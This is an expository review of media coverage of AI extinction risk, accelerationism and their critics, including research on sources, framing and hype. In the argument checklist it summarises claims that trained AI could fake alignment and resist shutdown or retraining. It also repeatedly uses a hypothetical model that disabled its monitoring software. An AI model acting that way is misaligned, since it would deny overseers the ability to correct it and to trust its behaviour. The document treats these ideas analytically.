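# How general-interest media cover AI risk and accelerationism

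## The positions in the debate and how coverage can be judged

Since 2023, newspapers, magazines and broadcasters have regularly reported a dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, and whether companies should develop it more slowly or as fast as they can. Specialists had argued over both questions for years before two short documents put them in the general news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, reported by Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The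 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build such systems.

The subject comes back in waves. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one a year since the pause letter. The wave of September 2026 followed a researcher's public resignation from the AI company Anthropic and a security incident involving AI agents.

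In this coverage, "AI risk" can mean any harm from AI, from a biased hiring program to human extinction. "Extinction risk" means only the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone, while "existential risk" also includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### Four positions

Some people fear that superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, could cause human extinction, and they want to slow or stop AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, holds the strongest form of this view. MIRI's *The Problem*, first posted in 2025, calls human extinction the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and puts the chance above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Others who share the worry give lower numbers.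 Hinton has said 10% within twenty years on one occasion and more than 50% on another. The blogger Scott Alexander has said between one in five and one in three, according to his opponent Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Much of the early work and money in this camp came from two overlapping communities, effective altruism (which tries to calculate how to do the most good) and rationalism (which tries to correct errors in human reasoning). Opponents call people in this camp "doomers", mostly as an insult.

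Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, with little or no restraint. Their best-known spokesman is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI companies. He answered the extinction statement within days in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the firm's website. That October, he defined accelerationism in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

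Present-harms critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Three days after the pause letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) criticized it for "fearmongering and AI hype" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The title refers to their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

Sceptics doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it would transform the world quickly if it came. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its large effects to take decades. But in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they deny being AI sceptics, and say their argument would hold even if capabilities improved rapidly, because putting AI to use is the slow part.

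That point matters more after the past year. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathises with the sceptics but lists what they now have to accommodate, including a computer-checked solution to one Millennium Prize problem and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams concludes that the good sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. An article that still represents scepticism with someone who says the technology doesn't work presents the weakest version of the sceptical case.

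A story framed as "risk against acceleration" therefore leaves out two of the four positions. It also leaves out the question of whether enormously powerful AI is coming soon. People who fear extinction and people who want to accelerate mostly agree that it is, but differ over what to do about it. Sceptics dispute the premise, and present-harms critics think it takes up room that should go to other things. The software engineer and critic Molly White objected to the two-sided framing in late 2023, when reporters were describing a leadership crisis at OpenAI as a contest between effective altruists and accelerationists. She wrote in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that there are "far more than two sides to this story". Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, likewise treats the "normal technology" view as a reply to both boosters and doomers.

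The two neglected positions aren't a single camp either. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against aggressive safety laws does not extend to laws on deepfakes, job losses or other harms of existing AI. Watters (2026), a critic of AI in education, rejects the word "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Some prominent people fit none of the four positions, including several executives who signed the extinction statement and went on building AI. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, reads this as a claim to power in which the leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

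### What effective accelerationists believe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the online movement that gave AI accelerationism its name and slogans. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announced it on Twitter in May 2022. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its reasoning, which starts from physics, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

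They write that matter that takes in energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). They treat life as one such arrangement and evolution as the process that favours arrangements good at copying themselves. Intelligence speeds the process up, because a creature that recognises patterns finds resources sooner. They extend the idea to firms and states, and conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence, since competition moves resources towards the organisations that use them best.

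The accelerationist policy is based on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher. Proponents take the theorem to say that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulation suppresses variance and so slows adaptation. They also argue that regulators use models far too simple for the system they want to steer, so it is better to let markets determine what a new technology is good for.

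The most contentious line in the *Notes* says e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Jezos expects consciousness will have to move into machines to reach the stars, and regards attachment to the human form as a prejudice like the belief that the sun circles the earth. The *Notes* treat unconscious machine minds as no cause for worry, assuming that evolution would select against them.

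One reader replied underneath with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because the "will of the universe" is for the patient's nutrients to return to the soil. The objection seems fair, because what physics favours is a separate question from what people ought to want, and the authors do little to connect the two. Andreessen's manifesto uses some of the same vocabulary, but he calls the union of markets and technology "pro-human" and insists that the machines work for us. So "accelerationist" covers both people who would welcome machine successors and people who think the idea is superstition.

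### The argument checklist

A reader can check an article against a short list of each position's main arguments to see which ones it includes. The extinction-risk position has four, and MIRI makes all of them.

1. Developers train AI systems and do not design them, so nobody can verify their goals. Engineers write the learning procedure; the procedure then produces a network whose workings they can't read. Good behaviour in tests doesn't settle the matter, because a system can give the answers its makers want without sharing their values. MIRI compares evolution, which selected people for passing on genes and ended up with creatures who like junk food.
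2. A more capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on and keeps that goal, so shutdown and retraining both count as obstacles. The argument needs no survival instinct and no malice.
3. Competing companies cannot stop alone. A cautious laboratory that halts does nothing to prevent an incautious one from carrying on.
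4. The remedy is a pause or a treaty. The 2023 letter asked for six months. MIRI wants a worldwide ban, and before that an "off switch": governments would track the specialised hardware and confine advanced work to a few monitored sites, so that they could shut it down.

The case for acceleration has five, nearly all of them in Andreessen's two essays.

1. Delay forgoes cures and growth. If AI would have prevented some deaths, slowing it causes them, and Andreessen calls this "a form of murder". He also expects higher productivity to raise wages and create jobs.
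2. Past fears of technology proved exaggerated. Electric light, cars, radio and the internet all set off panics. Andreessen grants that some technologies did do harm and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear.
3. Regulation entrenches large firms. He borrows a story from American Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. His modern case is the banking law of 2010, after which, he says, the biggest banks grew bigger.
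4. A rival country would take the lead. For Andreessen the greatest risk of all is that China wins and uses AI for authoritarian control at home and abroad.
5. Nobody can test the extinction claim. He asks what observation would falsify it and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near, and says he gets no answer beyond "You can't prove it won't happen!"

Present-harms critics make two central arguments. The first is that AI already hurts people and that identifiable companies are responsible. Gebru and colleagues name exploited workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, floods of synthetic media and power concentrated in few hands. They want rules that force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. The critics' second argument is that talk of "powerful digital minds" misdirects attention by exaggerating what the systems can do and shifting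 blame from the builders to the software.

Sceptics make two arguments. The first is that AI changes society only as people adopt it, and laws, habits and institutions slow adoption however good the models get. The second is that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harms that nobody predicted. They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

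Several of these arguments respond directly to each other, so a reader who gets only one side can't see the disagreement. Andreessen says AI has no goals because it isn't alive, any more than a toaster is. MIRI answers that Stockfish, a chess program, has no feelings but still works around obstacles to win, which is all MIRI means by having a "goal". To the argument from China, MIRI replies that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, so nobody wins the race. MIRI partly agrees with its opponents about testing, accepting that nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, since a system with no chance of seizing power may behave differently from one that has the chance. Andreessen takes this as proof that the claim of danger is unscientific, while MIRI takes it as the reason not to build superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without first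 solving the problem of its goals, and that doing so isn't especially hard. If they are right, most of MIRI's argument no longer holds, but readers won't learn this from an article that quotes only Andreessen on the other side.

### Frame, valence, standing and agenda-setting

Researchers who study news use four terms that the rest of the evidence depends on. A frame is the angle a story takes: what it treats as the problem, who is responsible and what should happen next. An invented event shows how much it can change. Suppose a company called Corvane delays a new model by three months, because in an internal test the model switched off a monitoring program that the testers had told it to leave alone. One reporter writes:

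> Corvane has held back its most powerful AI after the system disabled the software monitoring it. "We have no way to check what these models are aiming at," said a former Corvane researcher who wants an international halt.

Another takes the same announcement to the business desk:

> Corvane gave its Chinese rivals a three-month gift on Tuesday. Hospitals that had planned to use the new model to search for drugs will have to wait. "Every delay has a cost that nobody sees," said an investor in the company.

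And a third:

> Corvane postponed its new model on Tuesday but would not say what data it had used for training, or who would pay if the product failed at a customer's site. "This is a company with a faulty product," said a professor of consumer law.

Every detail in each version can be true. The danger comes from the machine in one, from the delay in another, and from the company's conduct in the last. A sceptic might write a fourth version, in which the test worked and the company fixed the fault before release, as normally happens in engineering.

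Valence is whether a story stresses benefits or drawbacks. It is easy to measure but can be over-interpreted. The former researcher's story and the law professor's are both negative about AI, yet they belong to camps that accuse each other of getting the subject wrong, so a count of negative articles can't show which position the coverage favors.

Standing means being heard in the news as a speaker, rather than only being talked about. Each Corvane story gives standing to one outsider, and the choice of outsider largely determines the story's frame. Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people think about, rather than what they conclude. If every outlet runs the Corvane story for a week, readers will think more about new models that misbehave, whichever frame is used, and less about the hiring software that has already rejected some of them.

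These terms help distinguish the camps' complaints about the press. When Gebru and colleagues say that imagined dangers distract from real ones, they are objecting to the agenda. Andreessen objects to standing, since he thinks believers in "killer AI" get a "stratospheric" amount of coverage, and he mocks the stories for always including a picture of a red-eyed robot from the *Terminator* films. Sinha objects to the vocabulary, arguing that "hallucination" implies a language model normally perceives the truth and has briefly failed to, and that "rogue agency" makes a security failure sound like a mind escaping. MIRI would presumably accept the criticism of "hallucination" but reject the criticism of "rogue agency", because the camps disagree about whether these systems pursue aims of their own.

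### Accuracy, balance and completeness

Critics of AI coverage often mix three standards. The first, accuracy, is whether the statements in an article are true. For a forecast, this can only mean reporting correctly who made it, on what grounds and with what conditions. Even so, checking for accuracy exposes many errors. MIRI's 90% applies to a world without an aggressive policy response, so an article that drops the condition misreports the number. A headline saying that experts expect AI to wipe out humanity in 2027, based on the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* by Alexander and others, would contain several errors. As Pinker recounts it, the killing happens in mid-2030, in the "race" ending, and 2027 was only the authors' single most likely year, with median estimates somewhat later.

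Coverage is balanced if opposing speakers get comparable room, and complete if the main arguments reach the reader, whoever makes them. An article can quote Hinton's 10% estimate and Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster, word for word and at equal length, and so be accurate and balanced without giving any reason to believe either man. A long interview with one MIRI researcher may present all four arguments for extinction risk in full, even though it is very unbalanced.

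False balance is the error of giving two views equal space when the evidence, or nearly everyone qualified to judge it, supports one of them. The usual example is climate reporting that paired a climate scientist with someone who denied that people were warming the planet, which left readers thinking that scientists were evenly divided. Journalists concluded that they should give views space in proportion to expert agreement, which works only when that agreement is known.

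People in the AI debate disagree about how much experts agree. MIRI points out that the signatories of the 2023 statement included the three most cited living scientists in the field, which makes equal time for a venture capitalist look like false balance. But the sentence they signed gives no probability and doesn't call for a ban, so it is weak support for a 90% risk estimate or a worldwide halt. The camps also don't accept each other's experts. Andreessen says that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and Gebru and colleagues say that many academics in the field depend on Silicon Valley's money.

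Past predictions don't settle who deserves the space either. Williams notes that in 2022 a panel of forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a forecast in 2021 that has held up well on the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but add that its predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, which they say Kokotajlo conceded. The people who expected fast technical progress were therefore largely right about the technology, but there is much less support for their view of how that progress affects the world.

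To give each side equal space, an editor must also decide how many sides there are, and choosing two already settles the larger question of which positions count. Completeness is easier to apply, because a reader can check whether an argument appears in an article without first deciding whether it is sound. But a 600-word news story can't cover thirteen arguments, and a fair critic wouldn't expect it to. Completeness makes more sense as a standard for a long feature, or for everything an outlet publishes on the subject over a month or a year.

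## Hand-coded studies of who is quoted and in what tone

Andreessen complains that believers in "killer AI" get too much coverage. Others make the opposite complaint, that newspapers mostly repeat what AI companies tell them. Researchers can test both claims by reading a few hundred articles and counting how often each happens. The work is slow, so samples are small, and most published studies use articles from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

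### How hand coding works

Researchers search a news database for a phrase such as "artificial intelligence", discard articles that only mention it in passing, and draw a random sample if too many are left. Then they write a codebook, a list of questions with fixed answers. The questions cover things like whom the article quotes, whether it mentions job losses, and whether it emphasises benefits or costs more. Several people, usually students, practise on a few articles before they code the rest.

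The codebook needs rules for cases that seem easy but that two coders might classify differently. In the business-desk version of the Corvane story, for example, an AI company's caution keeps hospitals waiting for a model that could search for drugs. One coder could mark the story positive because AI helps to find drugs, while another could mark it negative because every event in it is a loss. The coders therefore read some of the same articles separately and compare their answers before anyone relies on the totals.

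The share of answers on which they agree is a poor guide, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The usual correction is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80.

Suppose two coders mark the tone of ten articles. They agree that four are positive and four negative, and they split on the other two, so observed disagreement is 0.2. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two marks drawn at random from all twenty (ten positive, ten negative) differ, which is 10/19, or 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53, or 0.62.

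Now the same coders mark whether each article mentions human extinction. They agree that eight don't and disagree about the other two, so observed disagreement is still 0.2. But eighteen of the twenty marks are now "no", so two marks drawn at random would differ only 19% of the time. Alpha is −0.06, slightly worse than guessing, because the coders never agree that an article mentions extinction.

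Some researchers prefer measures that assume chance would spread the marks evenly over the categories. Those measures are much kinder to rare categories:

| | Tone | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Brennan and Prediger's kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Perreault and Leigh's index | 0.77 | 0.77 |

A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every study. A good average score across a whole codebook is also weak evidence that the coders reliably coded a rarely mentioned topic such as extinction.

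### Early counts in Britain and the United States

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, announcement or initiative, with products ranging from running shoes to brain preservation. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, including discrimination and privacy.

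The best-known figure from this work, 33%, has been reported as two different claims. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen wrote that 33% of unique *sources* came from industry. The Oxford Internet Institute wrote in its press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), that 33% of *articles* relied on industry sources.

The difference matters when comparing countries. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, found people from companies in 64.7% of articles, scientists in 29.1% and other experts, such as ethicists, in 23.6%. These are shares of articles with at least one such source, so the 64.7% can't be compared directly with the British figure for industry, which is about half as large. A story that quotes one chief executive and three professors counts in full towards the 64.7%, though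 only a quarter of its sources are from industry.

The study sampled 399 articles from January 2009 to September 2018, in proportion to what each of five newspapers published each year. Most of the sample comes from the New York Times, which published well over half of the articles the search found, while the New York Post published just 14. The study gives the total found as 2,485, though its counts for the five newspapers add up to 2,211. Its agreement score of 0.8 looks respectable, but it is on Perreault and Leigh's index. The score would be roughly 0.64 on Brennan and Prediger's kappa, which is the square of that index.

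On tone, Chuan and colleagues found a nearly even balance, with at least one benefit in 52.9% of articles and at least one risk in 47.6%. The balance varied widely by topic. Of the 143 articles mainly about business, 51 discussed only benefits and 15 only risks. Among articles mainly about ethics, 12 discussed only risks and 3 only benefits. Among those about politics, 16 discussed only risks and 6 only benefits. Ethics also became a more common topic, rising from 8.1% of articles in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018.

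The coders also scored how specifically articles described each risk or benefit, on a three-point scale. Articles were more specific about job losses, privacy and misuse than about any benefit, and fairly vague about threats to human existence. So readers who came across the idea of human extinction in an American newspaper before 2019 probably saw the warning without the reasoning behind it, such as why a machine might resist being switched off.

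Professors quoted in the news aren't necessarily independent of industry. For *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of all the mentions but only 18.3% of academic citations. Ten people in each country got at least 70% of the mentions. In interviews, journalists said that they call again on sources who speak well, and some admitted reusing quotations from other outlets' articles. Company ties may bring coverage, since companies have large publicity departments, but companies also hire professors who are already famous, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

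### Invested sources and the tone of a story

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, classified quoted people both by where they worked and by whether they had a stake in the particular AI product under discussion, through making, selling or developing it. This is better than classifying by workplace alone, because a university researcher who describes their own system counts as an invested source, while a company engineer who comments on somebody else's system does not.

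The study covered all 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022 that the database listed as having AI as a main subject and that discussed AI in the headline or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, with reliability alphas "generally exceeding 0.80". For tone, they recorded whether an article gave more weight to AI's benefits or to its costs, including difficulties and risks. They counted a benefit whether the article presented it as certain or possible.

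| Articles | Number | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208 | 46% | 37% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Quoting only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Quoting invested and other sources | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Quoting no invested source, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Neither side dominated in the remaining articles. The overall lead for benefits is largely due to the Journal, which supplied almost half the sample. If each paper were weighted equally, benefits would dominate 42% of articles and costs 40%.

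The gap between 71% and 12% is striking. Four in five articles quoted at least one invested source, and one in four quoted only invested sources. Activists appeared in eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those eight were mostly about costs. Costs also dominated 63% of the articles that quoted politicians or officials and 56% of those that quoted former employees.

Vicsek and colleagues write that the sources' position "significantly influenced the framing", but their numbers don't establish that. The event being covered can account for both the choice of source and the tone. A product launch is good news, and the reporter calls the company, whereas a wrongful arrest based on face recognition is bad news, and the reporter calls the arrested man's lawyer and a civil-liberties group. A reporter's attitude can also determine the choice of source, since a reporter who already distrusts a product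 will look for a former employee to quote. The 41 articles without invested sources also include some that quote no one. Opinion columns often quote no one, and they are often critical.

The choice of newspaper could also produce such a link, because a business paper covers more launches and covers them more favorably. But it can't explain the whole gap. If tone depended only on the outlet, any group of articles would have a benefit share between the Post's 29% and the Journal's 58%, apart from chance variation in small groups. Both 71% and 12% fall well outside that range. The kind of event or the kind of article could still explain the gap. Ruling them out would require comparing news reports of the same announcement that quote different people.

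There is also some direct evidence that sources don't simply determine an article's tone. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in AI, 21% focused mainly on its drawbacks, and a close reading showed that the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves. The share was 38% in the Times and 7% in the Journal.

The most common criticism, in 53% of all articles, was that AI didn't work very well. Concerns about power and regulation followed at 27%, bias and inequality at 25%, and surveillance at 20%. Mass unemployment came up in five articles and extinction in only a few. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and when they did appear, somebody was usually objecting to them. For example, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote in the Post asking journalists to stop "falling for the bedazzlement of seemingly magical AI systems".

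In the last year before ChatGPT, negative articles about AI in these papers were more likely to call the technology clumsy than dangerous, a difference that a count of negative stories alone would not show. Most of the critical coverage reflected two of the four positions, those of the sceptics and the present-harms critics.

### Who speaks, and for which frame

Counts of quoted people leave out an article's author, who speaks more than anyone else in it. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) includes the author. Its sample comes from one quality paper and one tabloid in each of four countries: the Wall Street Journal and New York Post in the US, the Guardian and Sun in the UK, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and BILD in Germany, and the Tages-Anzeiger and Blick in Switzerland. The articles ran from November 2020 to 17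 November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT's release. Of the 2,594 articles that mentioned AI, 1,588 did more than mention it.

Eleven coders went through these articles frame by frame and recorded who was speaking each time. They used six frames:

- boon and bane, which covers both salvation and apocalypse;
- progress, meaning practical uses and concrete dangers;
- economic consequences;
- scientific and technical uncertainty;
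- ethics and morality;
- public accountability, which includes regulation.

Brennan and Prediger's kappa was 0.70 for the frame and 0.72 for the speaker, which Zai and colleagues consider satisfactory.

They then ran software over the same articles. One program picked out named people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence. Another sorted the text into topics with a positive, negative or neutral feel, and two of the researchers matched the topics to the frames. The two methods gave very different pictures of who has a voice:

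| Speaker | Hand coding | Computer coding |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Non-scientific experts | 6.3% | almost none |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The program's figures for journalists and politicians are almost certainly wrong. Reporters hardly ever name themselves in their own stories, so a program that looks for names misses them. Politicians are easy to detect because their titles are given, and the program counted ministers who opened a research centre as well as those who gave an opinion about AI. Zai and colleagues also report no significant difference between the two methods' results, giving a chi-square of 56.2 on seven degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.22. That can't be right as printed, because a chi-square that large on seven degrees of freedom is overwhelming evidence of a difference.

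The two methods agreed more about subject matter than about tone. Both ranked the progress frame first, with 35.5% of frames by hand and about 30% by computer, and ethics last among the six. But the human coders found that speakers who used the progress frame mostly favoured AI, while the software classified them as mostly opposed. The program judged words by the words around them and did not analyse the argument. "The software catches deadly tumours that doctors miss" is praise, but "deadly", "tumours" and "miss" all sound like bad news. This is a reason to be cautious about any purely automatic count of positive and negative coverage.

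Of the frames that didn't come from journalists, business supplied 36%, scientists 31% and politicians 9%. Speakers mostly used frames close to their own work: politicians discussed regulation and the economy, business people the economy, and scientists technical uncertainty. Scientists also used the boon-and-bane frame, usually on the hopeful side, but politicians and business people were the most euphoric when they used it. The only sizeable group to talk more of apocalypse than of salvation combined interest groups, ordinary citizens and experts from outside science. That may surprise readers who think of extinction as a scientist's worry, although Hinton had not yet given his warnings in 2022.

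The codebook is poorly suited to the dispute over acceleration. Zai and colleagues count the fear that a country is falling behind in the AI race as a negative position, a kind of economic pessimism, but on the argument checklist it is one of the accelerationists' main arguments. Zai and colleagues would therefore count a German executive who says that Europe must build faster or become dependent on America as a critical voice. None of the six frames, and no topic in Chuan and colleagues' codebook, records whether a speaker wants AI development to go faster or slower. These researchers were studying other questions, and few newspaper readers had encountered the dispute over acceleration before 2023.

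### Does coverage spread hype?

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, made the best-known case that industry sources tend to lead AI coverage and that reporters often take claims about AI at face value. His 2024 essay, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, relies on British data, on a Canadian team that found "very few critical voices" in established media, and on Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors' review of 30 published studies. The review found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of the research. *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, a summary from the German research institute CAIS, likewise describes the tone of coverage in earlier studies as optimistic.

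Nielsen knows that many people in the technology industry believe the reverse. He mentions computer scientists who complain of relentless negativity and "killer robots", and the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented what she calls an AI panic. He accepts that such stories exist but thinks the research shows they are a minority. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from AI articles published in six German print media in 2019 and in 2022–23. They found that the dominant figures were human beings, so Andreessen's red-eyed Terminator was not typical of these images.

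Vicsek and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen. Most of the 208 articles they studied used no hype language. When hype did appear, it usually took up a sentence or two and typically came from someone developing the product. Disappointment was more common and sometimes ran through an entire article, as in a Times piece on how little had come of IBM's Watson. Even the Journal, which covered current products cheerfully, ran articles attacking AI hype. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a close reading of three newspapers on three continents that also qualifies the charge of hype.

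Much of this clash comes from different definitions of "hype". Nielsen uses the word to mean that reporters pass on companies' claims without checking them. Vicsek and colleagues use it to mean extravagant language about AI's promise combined with a rise in the amount of coverage. A short, unexcited article that repeats a press release about AI running shoes adds a little to hype under Nielsen's definition and nothing under theirs. An essay that argues that AI is more important than fire could add to hype under their definition but not under Nielsen's.

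Much of the American evidence also supports Nielsen, on his definition. Benefits were more prominent than drawbacks overall, four articles in five quoted someone with a stake in the product, and the quarter that quoted nobody else were overwhelmingly favourable. But more than half of all the articles mentioned AI's failings, and some reporters argued with their only source. To settle the question, coders would have to mark whether the reporter questioned each company claim, because a reporter who writes favourably about a product that works isn't necessarily gullible.

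The studies' different periods explain some of the remaining disagreement. AI coverage in the three American papers grew from 2016 to a peak in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023. The British study covers 2018, when coverage was rising. Vicsek and colleagues chose a year when coverage was falling, which made it hard for AI to meet their definition of hype. They accept that one year of coverage in three elite papers, two of which may be more critical than most, can't represent the press in general. Brause and co-authors' review appeared in 2023, too early to cover much of the new surge. The two conclusions can therefore both be largely true. British papers in 2018 often carried industry's message, and three elite American papers in 2021–22 were sober about the future but still relied on sources with a commercial interest.

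Sober coverage can still be inaccurate. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, the Journal reported that, according to researchers, "it is now time to reset expectations" for AI. Readers of these papers in mid-2022 had little warning of what was about to happen, but critics who treat hype as the main failing of AI journalism rarely consider that it can also understate AI's progress.

Vicsek and colleagues counted only hopeful exaggeration as hype and left out what some scholars call "doomsday hype", which combines enormous expectations for AI with predictions of catastrophe. This omission mattered little in a year when stories rarely mentioned extinction, but it matters a great deal after the pause letter. Gebru and her co-authors call extinction talk hype, whereas MIRI considers it a sincere warning, so a coder who has to decide whether an extinction story is "hype" must take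 a side in that disagreement.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

Few hand-coded studies examine the newer coverage, and none is as thorough as the work on 2021–22. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined the New York Times from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Of all the people mentioned, 61% worked in that industry and 3.5% came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called industry people "AI experts" but introduced a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

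If those numbers are right, industry's share of sources in the Times in 2024 was about double what Brennen, Howard and Nielsen had found in Britain in 2018. But Barakat doesn't give the number of articles or any measure of agreement between coders, and the work comes from a project that set out to explore industry influence. The period was also full of stories about technology companies. One of Barakat's examples is a report on a lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, against a group that studies online hate, and it isn't clear that this should count as coverage of AI.

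In German newspapers, by contrast, scientists and business people appeared in nearly equal numbers, according to *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, who studied ten papers from November 2022 to April 2024, partly by hand and partly by computer. They distinguished the ability to explain how a language model works and what its limits are, which they call epistemic expertise, from the practical skill of building one, which may come without any explanation. Practical skill dominated, so readers were short of independent assessments of whether the technology does what its makers claim, even though the newspapers included plenty of scientists.

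This distinction fits the extinction debate poorly because the people who build AI disagree with each other. A newspaper could print Hinton's fears beside a chief executive's reassurance and still be quoting only people from the AI industry.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that the tone moved towards caution and even alarm, though grand language continued. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse*, found a "Revolutionary" frame in news about both generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and big data, so newspapers may describe new technologies this way in general. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, report that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal wrote most often about generative AI's social and economic effects, and assigned responsibility for ethical problems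 to society more often than to individuals.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, is one of the few counts in which extinction appears by name. It covers 74 hand-coded articles, many of them apparently opinion pieces, and sorts the coders' labels into groups. Ethics was the largest with 16 articles, followed by regulation with 10 and risk with 9. According to the sample summary for the risk group, AI is developing too fast, ChatGPT is a small step from human-level AI, and this is a major existential risk. That is close to a complete extinction warning, but it doesn't explain why a more capable system would be dangerous.

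## Computer analysis of how coverage changed over time

Most hand-coded studies cover a short period, but software can count words in hundreds of thousands of articles, so researchers can follow coverage over many years and compare it before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. However, programs always count something simpler than what researchers want to know. Zai and colleagues, for example, found that their software misclassified praise as criticism.

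### What each method picks up

Here is another invented sentence about Corvane:

> A former Corvane researcher warned on Tuesday that AI could wipe out the human race.

In the simplest method, a dictionary count, researchers list words that stand for an idea, and software finds the articles that contain them. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, collected Wall Street Journal articles with at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 risk words, all forms of 22 roots such as "risk", "danger", "threat" and "fear". The roots don't include "warn" or "extinction", so the Corvane sentence has an AI term but no risk word. Its article would still count if "risk" appeared elsewhere in it, which is likely. Articles counted by mistake are a bigger problem. One about Harvard's endowment counted because it mentioned threats to university funding and, separately, a "beneficial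 use of artificial intelligence" at MIT.

A topic model needs no word list. It finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles. The standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation, ignores word order and treats each article as a mixture of topics:

chance that a word in the article is "human" = sum, over all topics, of (topic's share of the article × chance of "human" in that topic)

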